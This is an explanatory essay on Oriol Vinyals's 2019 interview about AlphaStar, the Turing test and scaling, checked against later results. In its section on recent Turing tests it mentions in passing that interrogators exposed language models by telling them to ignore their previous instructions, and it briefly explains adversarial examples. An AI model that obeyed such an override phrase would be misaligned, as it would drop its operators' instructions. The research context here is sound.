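# Oriol Vinyals's 2019 interview with Lex Fridman on AlphaStar and general intelligence, and how its predictions held up

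## What was AlphaStar, and what did Vinyals claim for it?

Lex Fridman Podcast's *Oriol Vinyals*, published on 29 April 2019, is a 106-minute interview with Oriol Vinyals, then a senior research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI company in London. He and David Silver led the DeepMind team behind AlphaStar, the first program to beat a top professional at the video game StarCraft II. Before university, in Spain, Vinyals played the original StarCraft, and he reckons he was among the top 32 players in Europe for a couple of years. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* recounts that at Berkeley he belonged to the team whose bot won the first StarCraft competition for AIs in 2010. He then worked at Google Brain, also part of Google, on sequence-to-sequence learning, in which a neural network turns one series of items into another, such as a French sentence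 into an English one. He and Fridman also discussed the Turing test (a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a human), the limits of deep learning, and artificial general intelligence or AGI, a contested term for AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. But AlphaStar took up most of the first hour, and Vinyals kept returning to it for examples.

Blizzard Entertainment's StarCraft II is a war game, usually for two players. Each begins with a few workers, who mine minerals and gas. The player spends these on buildings, technology and soldiers, and wins by destroying the other side's buildings. The three races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg, have different units and call for different play. Vinyals compares the game to chess, with changes that make it much harder for a machine. Players start with almost no pieces and have to build the rest. They can't see the other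 side of the board unless they send a unit to look. They don't take turns, and the game advances 22 times a second whether or not they act. They also have far more actions to choose from. Vinyals put Go at about 400 possible moves, while AlphaStar had roughly 10²⁶ legal actions at each step, according to DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*.

### How it learned to play

AlphaStar's play came entirely from a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which training adjusts. The Berkeley bot had run on hand-written rules, such as attacking with more than three units and retreating when the enemy had more. Vinyals wanted AlphaStar to learn all of that from data.

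At each step the network received an overview map and a list of the units in view, with the type, health, position and owner of each. The current list was not enough, because so much of the map is hidden. If an enemy worker headed to the top right a minute ago, there may be a new base there by now. So the network also used what it had observed and done since the start of the game to predict its next action. Vinyals described this as machine translation with more complicated words. AlphaStar was a sequence model, a network that reads a series of items and predicts what comes next, and he said the code was almost the same as for translating text.

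At 22 steps a second, a ten-minute StarCraft game is a sequence of 22 × 60 × 10 = 13,200 steps. The team shortened this by letting the network observe the game only when it acted, and having it choose with each action how long to wait before the next one. That cut most games to about 1,000 to 1,500 actions, which Vinyals thought was well within reach of the sequence models of the day. However, the network could not react to anything that happened during a wait until the wait was over.

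Training began with imitation learning, in which the network learned to predict what a human player would do next. Blizzard had released a very large collection of replays, and the team kept those of players above about 3,500 on Blizzard's skill rating, on which Vinyals put the world's best at 7,000. The team also gave the network the rating of the player in each replay, so they could then set the level at which it played. At a low setting, the agent ran a worse economy and clicked less. At 6,000, it beat every computer opponent built into the game but played far below a real 6,000 player. Vinyals placed it around gold or perhaps platinum, which are leagues in the middle of the ladder.

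AlphaStar started from human play, though reinforcement learning from scratch would have been a purer method. In that method, the program acts at random, is rewarded for winning, and repeats. Vinyals called exploration the core problem of StarCraft. Workers mine on their own when a game begins, so nearly any random command takes one off the job and does harm. Good plans also take many steps. To open a second base, a player has to pick a worker, move it to a suitable spot, put up the building, wait for it to finish and then send more workers over. Random clicking will almost never complete those steps, so the program never learns that they help. The team tried learning from scratch anyway with self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. The agents learned to attack with all their workers, which works well enough against a copy that hasn't learned to defend.

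Later measurements support him. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained cut-down versions of AlphaStar to measure what each component contributed, and reported the results in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* paper on the finished system. Without human data, the agent scored 149 on an internal scale where a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's "very easy" bot scores 418. An agent trained only by imitation scored 936. One that started from imitation and then trained by reinforcement learning, while being pulled back towards human play, scored 1,540.

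Once the agents could play, self-play had a different problem. StarCraft strategies beat one another in circles, as in rock, paper, scissors, and an agent that plays only itself tends to perfect a few of them and never encounter the rest. Vinyals had in mind what players call cheese, which means sneaky, all-or-nothing openings such as hiding buildings next to the enemy's base. His solution was the AlphaStar League, a population of agents with different styles, some using cheese and others focused on gathering resources, in which new agents trained against earlier ones. He called it a Battle.net for agents, after the online service where StarCraft players find opponents. The first league ran for 14 days, and some of its agents played 200 years' worth of games.

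Vinyals described plain self-play as "stuck", and the tests in the *Nature* paper show the problem in more detail. An agent that trained only against its current self ended up almost as strong as one that also faced past versions (1,519 points compared with 1,540). But it had forgotten how to beat strategies it once beat. Its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent.

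### Ten wins and a loss

DeepMind played the first matches in secret. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2019) dates them to 12 and 19 December 2018. The first opponent was Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, a professional who normally plays Zerg. He had to play Protoss because AlphaStar could play only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map. AlphaStar won 5–0. After another week of training, it beat Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa and one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, by the same score.

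On 24 January 2019 DeepMind announced the results, and MaNa played one more game against AlphaStar, live. In December AlphaStar had seen every visible unit on the map at once. This time it had to move a camera around, as people do, and MaNa won by exploiting what Korzekwa calls AlphaStar's blatant failure to manage its units sensibly. Korzekwa considers whether AlphaStar lost because of the camera, because the new version had trained for only seven days, or because of flaws that had been there all along and that MaNa needed a few games to find. Korzekwa leans towards the first two explanations but does not rule out the third. In the *Nature* tests, the camera lowered an imitation-trained agent's win rate against the game's elite bot from 96% to 87%.

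Despite AlphaStar's ten-to-one score against professionals, Vinyals did not call it "superhuman" on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he raised the word himself and rejected it. He claimed that AlphaStar had beaten a professional for the first time and played at the level of a professional or a high Grandmaster, a rank held by the top 200 players in a region. He said the agents were "absolutely not" impossible to beat. A risky, sneaky strategy can always win a game of StarCraft, he said, and the professionals had not known what to expect from such an alien opponent. He also said that AlphaStar did not scout at some points and that invisible units would have caught it out.

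### The argument about clicks

Many viewers thought that AlphaStar had beaten two humans only by clicking faster. StarCraft rewards speed, and a small army under perfect control can beat a bigger one. In its January announcement, DeepMind reported averages of about 280 actions a minute for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and an average delay of 350 milliseconds between AlphaStar's seeing something and acting on it. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicks or reactions. Five days later, it clarified that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's number, and that in bursts AlphaStar sometimes took effective actions at a higher rate than either player.

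Short bursts of speed matter most, so Korzekwa looked for them in the replays. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar peaked at 495 actions a minute over five seconds, during the battle that probably decided the game. MaNa peaked at 615, but that was early in the game, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building for no obvious purpose. In 15 other replays of professionals, peaks during combat mostly fell between 200 and 350, and Korzekwa could not confidently credit any human with more than 450. AlphaStar's lowest peak in a win over MaNa was just under 500, with no misplaced clicks. Korzekwa judged by eye which moments counted as combat, so the figures are rough, but the gap is large. It seems safe to say that speed helped AlphaStar a good deal in December, and that DeepMind was wrong to dismiss it in the January announcement.

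By April Vinyals conceded much of this. He said professionals make 300 to 800 actions a minute, of which perhaps 300 can be precise, while older bots made up to 40,000. AlphaStar had first picked up human habits through imitation, including pointless repeat clicks, but self-play did not guarantee that its speed and accuracy would stay human. The team had looked at how fast professionals act and dropped any of AlphaStar's actions above a cutoff, which he now thought was "probably set a bit too high". He also volunteered that AlphaStar had an advantage in detecting invisible units. People have to watch for a faint shimmer on the screen, while AlphaStar received a plain signal that something was there. He did not think anyone could fully model a human player's muscles, precision and tiredness, so the next version would need more rules.

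For the *Nature* experiments, DeepMind allowed AlphaStar at most 22 actions in any five seconds and required it to use the camera. TLO vouched for the new conditions and said AlphaStar's control no longer felt superhuman, though by then he was a co-author of the paper. Korzekwa made a more independent check of games from the summer of 2019 that players believed they had played against AlphaStar. The opponent never exceeded 380 actions per minute, and its peaks came outside combat.

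The paper also tested how limiting the agent's speed affected its performance. Halving the limit lowered the agent's score from 1,540 to 1,536. Removing the limit lowered it to 1,392, perhaps because the agents spent their training refining unit control and neglected strategy. These scores come from games between programs, though, so they don't establish how much the bursts helped against MaNa.

### What he had expected

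Vinyals was too pessimistic about AlphaStar at nearly every stage, and he said so on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Around 2014, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis suggested that he try StarCraft again at DeepMind with reinforcement learning, and the idea "sounded very science fiction". When Vinyals decided to give the project much of his time, he still thought "it probably is impossible to do the full thing", meaning a whole game with only a neural network playing. He went ahead because he saw smaller problems worth solving along the way, and because Blizzard's replays suited his years of work on language and sequences. When somebody at Blizzard's convention in November 2018 asked to play against AlphaStar, he answered that it was still a bit early, but it beat TLO less than six weeks later.

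Before that match, he emailed the team to predict that AlphaStar would lose 5–0. He expected this because the team had only measured AlphaStar against DeepMind's best in-house player, who was rated about 5,000, and TLO was much stronger than that even with his second-choice race. After that prediction proved wrong, he expected MaNa, who was rated another thousand points higher, to be impossible to beat, and he would have been relieved to win a single game.

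The generous click limit does not excuse these forecasts, since he knew the conditions when he made them. Later in the interview, he said he had known that imitation and a league of agents would be key for StarCraft, and that not much more turned out to be necessary. Hindsight may have slightly distorted his memory, but if it is accurate, he picked the methods that mattered and misjudged how far they would go.

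### The full game, October 2019

Vinyals wanted AlphaStar's method to work for Terran and Zerg too, to make sure the team had not accidentally built something that suited only Protoss. He also wanted AlphaStar to read its opponent better. He doubted that it understood much of what the other player was doing, or that it tried to trick anyone, as a good poker player would. The *Nature* paper came out on 30 October 2019, six months after the interview.

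By then DeepMind had rebuilt the league. It trained twelve agents for 44 days, four for each race. Of each four, one was a main agent, which tried to beat everybody, one was a "main exploiter", which played only against the main agents to expose their weaknesses, and two were "league exploiters", which looked for strategies that no player in the league could handle. A second DeepMind post, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), compares the exploiters to friends who practise particular strategies against you so that you learn to counter them. The system periodically added frozen copies of all these agents to the league, which grew to almost 900 players.

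A main agent played 35% of its games against current main agents and 50% against past players, and it met the harder past players more often. A player's weight in the draw was (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's chance of beating that player and p is a positive number that sets how strongly the draw favours difficult opponents. If p = 1, a player that the agent beats 90% of the time has weight 0.1, and one that it beats 40% of the time has weight 0.6, so the harder player comes up six times as often. A player that it always beats never comes up. The other 15% of games were against opponents it could no longer beat and earlier main exploiters. Adding both sorts of exploiter raised the main agent from 1,540 points to 1,824 in the paper's tests.

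DeepMind then entered the agents on Battle.net's European server under anonymous accounts, against players who had agreed to the experiment but did not know when they were playing an agent. The Protoss agent earned a rating of 6,275, the Terran agent 6,048 and the Zerg agent 5,835. All three were at Grandmaster level, and Vinyals and colleagues put them above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players. The Protoss agent won 25 of its last 30 games, and the other two each won 18 of theirs. So the method carried over to the other races, though each race needed its own network and Protoss remained the strongest.

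His refusal to say "superhuman" held up too. The paper calculates a rating of 6,334 for TLO from his 200 most recent games, slightly above the best of the three agents. By the paper's formula, TLO would have had about a 54% chance of winning a new match. AlphaStar had beaten him 5–0 the previous December, when he played his second-choice race and AlphaStar had a looser limit on its clicks.

The paper has no direct test of AlphaStar's ability to read its opponent, and the reports from the ladder are not encouraging. Korzekwa describes agents that blocked themselves into their own base, squeezed their army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one well-placed enemy, and stuck to a plan that was failing. MaNa said he could still spot weaknesses. Dave Churchill, a StarCraft AI researcher who had reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies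 it had not seen before and "not yet even close" to world champion level. There is some evidence on the other side, because the main agents did steadily better during training against 17 strategies that DeepMind had kept out of the league.

But those were fixed strategies, whereas a person who plays the same opponent many times will look for its habits. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their anonymous games did not directly measure how well the agents would withstand this. DeepMind had worked to prevent such play. After 50 games, some players noticed three accounts that had all played the same number of games, so the team ended that round early and began switching accounts. DeepMind still considered its benchmark met and declared the StarCraft II challenge complete.

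## Did passing the Turing test need the breakthrough he expected?

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 as a variation on a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, and the man tries to pass for the woman. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would misidentify the players as often as before. He also predicted that computers around the year 2000 would fool 30% of interrogators after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was a prediction, though people often quote it as the pass mark, which makes the test easier.

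On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, Vinyals said he loved the Turing test and thought it fairly well defined. He and his colleagues had once adapted their machine translation work into a neural chatbot, which he considered much too limited to pass. Fridman was unimpressed by the bots in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest. The contest ended in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). Fridman wanted a richer conversation, like an hour over beers at a bar, and asked Vinyals how far away that was.

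Vinyals thought "we're quite far" from passing the Turing test. He found GPT-2, OpenAI's new language model, very impressive. It was a sequence model trained on text. But he would not take on the full test himself and probably would not recommend it for a PhD.

### No way to attack it

Vinyals took his reason from an essay by the mathematician Richard Hamming. In his retelling, teleportation and time travel would be magnificent achievements, but physicists don't build careers on them because nobody knows how to make progress. On this view, a grand challenge is worth working on only if there is some way to attack it. Vinyals had known the steps for StarCraft but did not know what the plan for conversation would look like.

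Fridman objected that Vinyals had said the same thing about StarCraft a few years before, and joked that Vinyals would probably be the one to pass the Turing test in three years. Vinyals conceded that progress is "a bit unpredictable". But his long experience working on language made him think that the statistical approach was "not gonna cut it" and that the field needed a breakthrough, whose timing nobody could predict.

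Vinyals had no plan, which was a good reason to spend his own time elsewhere but weak evidence that learning from ever more text would fail. A method can work before anybody understands how far it will go, as he had just seen with AlphaStar.

### What changed by 2022

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which had a similar design to GPT-2 but more than 100 times as many weights and far more training text. It wrote much better, but it was awkward to talk to because it had only learned to continue a text. Given a question, it might answer or add more questions, as if completing a list.

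OpenAI dealt with this by training on human feedback. People first wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network learned to predict those rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning, with the second network's predictions as the reward. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way and released it on 30 November 2022.

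Vinyals had returned to the Lex Fridman Podcast that July, four months before ChatGPT. Fridman asked whether an AI could replace either of them in the conversation. Vinyals said that three years earlier he would have answered "we're very far", but since then he had seen "the power of this imitation" at the scale of the internet. Models had absorbed basic knowledge about the world into their weights by learning to predict a huge variety of human exchanges.

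When Vinyals later explained why AI conversation seemed closer, he credited imitation and scale, the statistical approach he had doubted, and did not mention a new kind of method. He was still cautious, and said only that interesting interviews between AIs might be possible in his lifetime. The models learned by passively observing data, their weights stopped changing once people began talking to them, and they could hold only about 2,000 words of a conversation in working memory. He wanted something closer to a lifetime of experience.

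### Five minutes, then fifteen

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported the first experiments in which a machine passed the three-player version. The interrogator had five minutes to question a person and an AI on a split screen before choosing which was human. A machine that interrogators can't tell from a person should be chosen as the human about half the time. Some earlier experiments used an easier format, in which the interrogator talks to a single partner and has nobody to compare them with.

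The experiments involved 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They played 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with simple hand-written rules, to check that interrogators could spot a poor imitation.

They also compared two prompts. The short one told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator it was human, and gave it some recent news and details of the game. The persona prompt also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

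In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) added a 15-minute version with 205 new participants from Prolific. This version used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators chose the machine as the human.

| System | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | – |
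| GPT-5, persona prompt | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1, short prompt | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt to be the human 73% of the time, far more often than they chose the actual human. Llama 3.1, Meta's openly available model, averaged 56% with the same prompt. With the short prompt, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and Llama 3.1 to 38%, while GPT-4o, at 21%, did no better than ELIZA at 23%.

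So the result depends heavily on a paragraph of instructions that people wrote. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a developer could train the same behaviour into a model. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen grants that the models may be better at appearing human than at working out how to do so.

A newer model seems to have managed both. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes a test run in Finnish in May 2026, for which ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own persona prompt from a short description of the experiment. The persona was a casual Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes short, imperfect sentences and avoids lists. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three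 times.

Segersven and Henttonen had expected the model to fail, because it had probably been trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written language. Many judges relied on that difference, citing colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 interim judgements, but only two of those were correct. In 2019 Vinyals had wondered whether a proper Turing test should be in English or in any language, so this result partly meets a harder version of the test that he had considered. Still, 36 games are too few to rule out a modest advantage for the judges.

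### Is that a conversation over beers?

Vinyals described passing as fooling someone into thinking there is a human on the other side. Language models have passed by that description. But he was answering a question about an hour of conversation in a bar, and he spoke of the "full" Turing test, so it would be unfair to judge his prediction by five minutes of small talk.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that short time limits explain the earlier passes. They let interrogators at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand talk for as long as they liked, about 14 minutes on average. In 36 of 37 games, the interrogator correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers also ran Turing's original game, in which a man imitates a woman, and only 16 of 37 interrogators got it right. GPT-4-Turbo therefore failed badly by Turing's own standard, which compares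 how often interrogators are wrong in the two games.

This result probably reflects the model and its prompt more than the length of the games. GPT-4-Turbo is older than the models that passed, and its prompt specified formal language and answers of up to two sentences, nearly the opposite of the persona that worked in San Diego. GPT-4o lost about four games in five there with the short prompt, even though those games lasted five minutes at most. Temtsin and colleagues also found that a game's length had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right. They suggest their result may extend to other language models, but GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2 have since done much better.

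Longer games may help interrogators a little. In the five-minute experiments, they did better against Llama in games that ran longer. Llama's score among Prolific participants also fell from 65% to 56% when Jones and Bergen raised the time limit from five minutes to 15, though that drop could be chance. GPT-5 scored 17 points below GPT-4.5, but both the model and the time limit had changed. Within the 15-minute games, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) likewise found no significant effect of length when people read finished group discussions and tried to pick out the human ones, but those readers couldn't ask questions.

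A test's length is also a poor measure of how much people say in it. The Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but each judge asked only about five questions on average, while also answering somebody else's. Conversations in the 15-minute English games had a median of 22 messages, so those games were probably the harder test. At that rate, an hour-long conversation would have nearly 90 messages.

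Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges, for future work. Experts could well do better. Knowing about language models did not help the ordinary participants, but the most accurate interrogators were those who typed something bizarre or used a known trick, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Few people tried either. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12%.

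Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules for a much stricter test as part of a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass by the end of 2029. Each of three judges interviews the computer and three humans for two hours apiece. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median ranking for humanness has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which concerns a similarly demanding test, was at one point May 2029.

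Limited memory, one obstacle to an hour's conversation, is no longer a problem. At an ordinary speaking pace, an hour is around 9,000 words, so a model with the 2,000-word memory Vinyals described in 2022 would have lost the start of the conversation well before the end. Current models can hold many times that. A good model with a good persona prompt would probably get through an hour with an ordinary, unsuspecting person, at least by text, though it is much less certain that it would get through an hour with a suspicious expert.

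### Was human feedback the breakthrough?

Vinyals never said what would count as a breakthrough, so this part of his prediction is hard to judge. The best candidate is training on human feedback, which turned a program that continued text into one that answers people. It did this by rewarding whole answers, whereas GPT-2 had learned only to predict the next piece of text. Someone who thinks GPT-3 could never have become ChatGPT without human feedback could fairly say Vinyals was right.

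But the idea was not new. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. The network that supplies the reward is also a statistical model, fitted to examples of what people prefer. The overall method, imitation and then reinforcement learning, looks a lot like AlphaStar's. Vinyals said he had no plan for conversation, but something close to his plan for StarCraft turned out to work.

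The experiments in San Diego also suggest that human feedback was not what made the models seem human. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on such feedback, and with the short prompt it did about as well as ELIZA. That training usually produces a polite, thorough assistant, which is easy to recognise. It probably helped in the Turing test mainly by making a model reliably follow an instruction to act like a shy teenager, while the model learned how such a person writes by imitating enormous amounts of text. Jones and Bergen did not compare the same model before and after feedback training, so their results don't show exactly how much each contributed. On balance, human feedback looks like an extension of the statistical approach, and Vinyals was wrong to think that approach could not produce a convincing conversation.

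Vinyals's advice to students holds up better. Jones ran these experiments for the doctorate he finished in 2025, but the models he tested were built by large companies, and no PhD student could have afforded to build them.

### The assistant

Vinyals did recommend several more manageable problems related to the Turing test. For one of them, he asked whether researchers could make the existing Google Assistant better and "fully neural", and he was starting to believe that the time had come to attempt challenges like this. Building a better assistant turned out to be most of what passing the test required, since the models that passed in San Diego were general-purpose assistants with a persona prompt added.

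Google released a chatbot called Bard in March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. In December it announced Gemini, a family of models whose development Vinyals helps lead. In February 2024 it renamed Bard "Gemini" and let Android users choose it over Google Assistant. A year later it announced that Gemini would replace the Assistant on most phones by the end of 2025, then extended the deadline into 2026. Gemini still uses ordinary software to set an alarm or play a song, but a neural network now interprets the request and writes the reply, which is the part Vinyals wanted a network to learn.

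## Was he right that scale works but would not solve generalization?

Vinyals's doubts about the Turing test came from a broader worry about generalization, which means performing well on cases that differ from the training data. He named it when Fridman asked about the limits of deep learning. "All that we're doing is fitting functions to data", he said, and a fitted function can go badly wrong where there was no data to fit. Fridman asked whether the training data could simply grow to cover everything in the test. Vinyals replied that more data and bigger models had worked in StarCraft, translation and language, and were maybe "the only single formula that still delivers". He said people kept thinking that a network could never generalize to some task, and then a larger network did. But he did not think scale would fundamentally solve the problem, and he wanted to combine neural networks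 with programs.

His evidence was adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. In a famous case from 2014, Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google took a photo that a network labelled a panda with 58% confidence. After they made changes too small for a person to notice, the network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

Vinyals attributed this to the mathematics. A network is many matrices multiplied together, so there are always corner cases to find. The simplest such network multiplies each number in a photo by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A colour photo of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker raises each number by 0.007 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 0.007 where the weight is negative. Each change raises the score by only 0.00007, but together they raise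 it by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by about 0.03. Real networks have many layers, but an attacker with access to the weights can still calculate which way to change each pixel.

### Pictures and sound as sequences

Vinyals trusted the formula partly because it worked on so many kinds of data. He recalled changing a line of code in a translation system so that it took in images. The next day, it was writing captions. He saw no basic difference between text, pictures and speech, as long as a network could turn each into lists of numbers. He thought a sequence model could then learn to produce the right output, given enough examples.

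This view has held up very well. In 2020 researchers at Google cut photos into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and fed them to a transformer, the standard network for text, as if they were words. A photo of 224 × 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 196 squares. In 2021 Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind trained a vision network to turn a picture into vectors like those a language model uses for words. The language model could then describe the picture without any change to its weights. The Gemini models he helps lead have been trained on text, images, audio and video together since 2023.

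The main exception is image and video generation, where many models start with random noise and clean up the whole picture over many steps instead of predicting one piece after another. Vinyals does not seem to think video has caught up with text. In a later interview, Unsupervised Learning's *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*, he was still discussing what a "GPT moment" for video and images would look like.

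### Did more data and bigger models keep delivering?

Vinyals later helped measure how the formula behaves. In 2022 he, Jordan Hoffmann and other colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted an equation to the results:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A and B are constants, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because writers are not fully predictable. Adding weights shrinks the second term, but halving it takes nearly eight times as many weights (2^(1/0.34)).

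The equation implied that companies had been building models too large for their data. To check, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used roughly the same amount of computing but had four times as many weights and only 300 billion training tokens. So Vinyals was right that data matters as well as model size. But the equation applies to text of the same sort as the training text, which makes it poor evidence about generalization.

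By late 2024 many people thought scaling was reaching its limits. Ilya Sutskever, who had invented sequence-to-sequence learning with Vinyals and Quoc Le, told a conference that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, would end in its current form because there is only one internet. Vinyals disagreed when Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. He attributed the model's improvement to better pretraining and better training afterwards, called the gain over Gemini 2.5 as big as any the team had seen, and added "No walls in sight!" in a post reproduced by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*. He was promoting his own product, and the post includes no measurements.

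OpenAI published some a year later. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. His measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average loss over many such predictions. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. From the first model to the last, the geometric average of the probability assigned to the correct next token rose from about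 37% (e^−0.99) to 47% (e^−0.76).

The improvement was very uneven. OpenAI tested 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.

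People disagree about what caused the jump. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary research at once. The test set was small, and Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shows that the loss has also fallen over time at Anthropic, a rival company. None of this shows how much of the improvement came from size and how much from better methods. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would help a lot in separating the two.

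Even so, pretraining clearly still works, though it was not the only source of progress. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. For a couple of years, most of OpenAI's progress came from reinforcement learning.

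### Imitation first, then reward

o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Like AlphaStar and ChatGPT, such models learn by imitation first, from ordinary text and usually then from examples of good answers. They then practise on problems for which a computer can check the result, such as mathematics and code.

The reason for the order is also similar. Vinyals explained that after a game of a thousand actions, it is very hard to tell which actions won it, and that imitation had let the team avoid tackling this problem directly. A language model that started from random text would do even worse. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token answers, so the model would almost never produce a correct one to reward.

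In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that one step, training on human examples of worked reasoning, was optional. It skipped that step for its R1-Zero model and rewarded the model mainly for correct answers. The model's score on an American school mathematics contest rose from 16% to 71%. But DeepSeek had started with a model already trained on trillions of tokens of text, so it had still learned by imitating human text first.

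Practice was easier to supply for AlphaStar than it is for a language model. Two copies of AlphaStar could play as many games as DeepMind could pay for, and each game had a winner. A language model has no such opponent in most subjects, so somebody has to provide problems and a reliable way to mark the answers. Vinyals makes this point on Unsupervised Learning, where he says that data limits reinforcement learning for language models in a way it never did for games. AlphaStar also had to act in real time, while a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers.

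He also thinks training on narrow subjects like mathematics and code generalizes surprisingly well. The evidence for this is somewhat mixed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on a broad index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked at four measures and found that one, based on WeirdML, did not speed up. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One possible explanation is that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of setting. If so, the models improved fastest on the kinds of work they were trained on, which is close to what worried Vinyals in 2019.

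### A program that sorts

His best example of what he called "strong generalization" was sorting numbers. Suppose a network trains on lists of up to five whole numbers from 0 to 99. There are ten billion (100⁵) possible lists of five, too many to train on them all, but a good network will correctly sort many that weren't in its training data. The list 7, 350, 2, 91, 4, 12 is longer than any in training, and 350 is out of range, so nothing in training guarantees that the network will sort it correctly. It might leave out the 350 or write 91 twice, and its excellent score on short lists would not show how likely such errors were.

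A program can sort the same list by repeatedly finding the smallest number it has not yet placed and putting it in the next position. It places 2, then 4, 7, 12, 91 and 350. A short proof shows that this works for lists of any length and numbers of any size. After k steps, the first k positions hold the k smallest numbers in order. This is trivially true when k is 0. If it is true after k steps, the next number placed is at least as large as those before it and no larger than those left over, so it is also true after k + 1 steps.

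Vinyals had seen networks fail this way in his own research. In 2015 he, Meire Fortunato and Navdeep Jaitly trained networks to find the outline that a rubber band would make around pins in a board. A network trained on boards with 5 to 50 pins found the exact outline about 70% of the time with 50 pins, 50% with 100 and 1% with 500, although even its wrong outlines enclosed nearly the right area.

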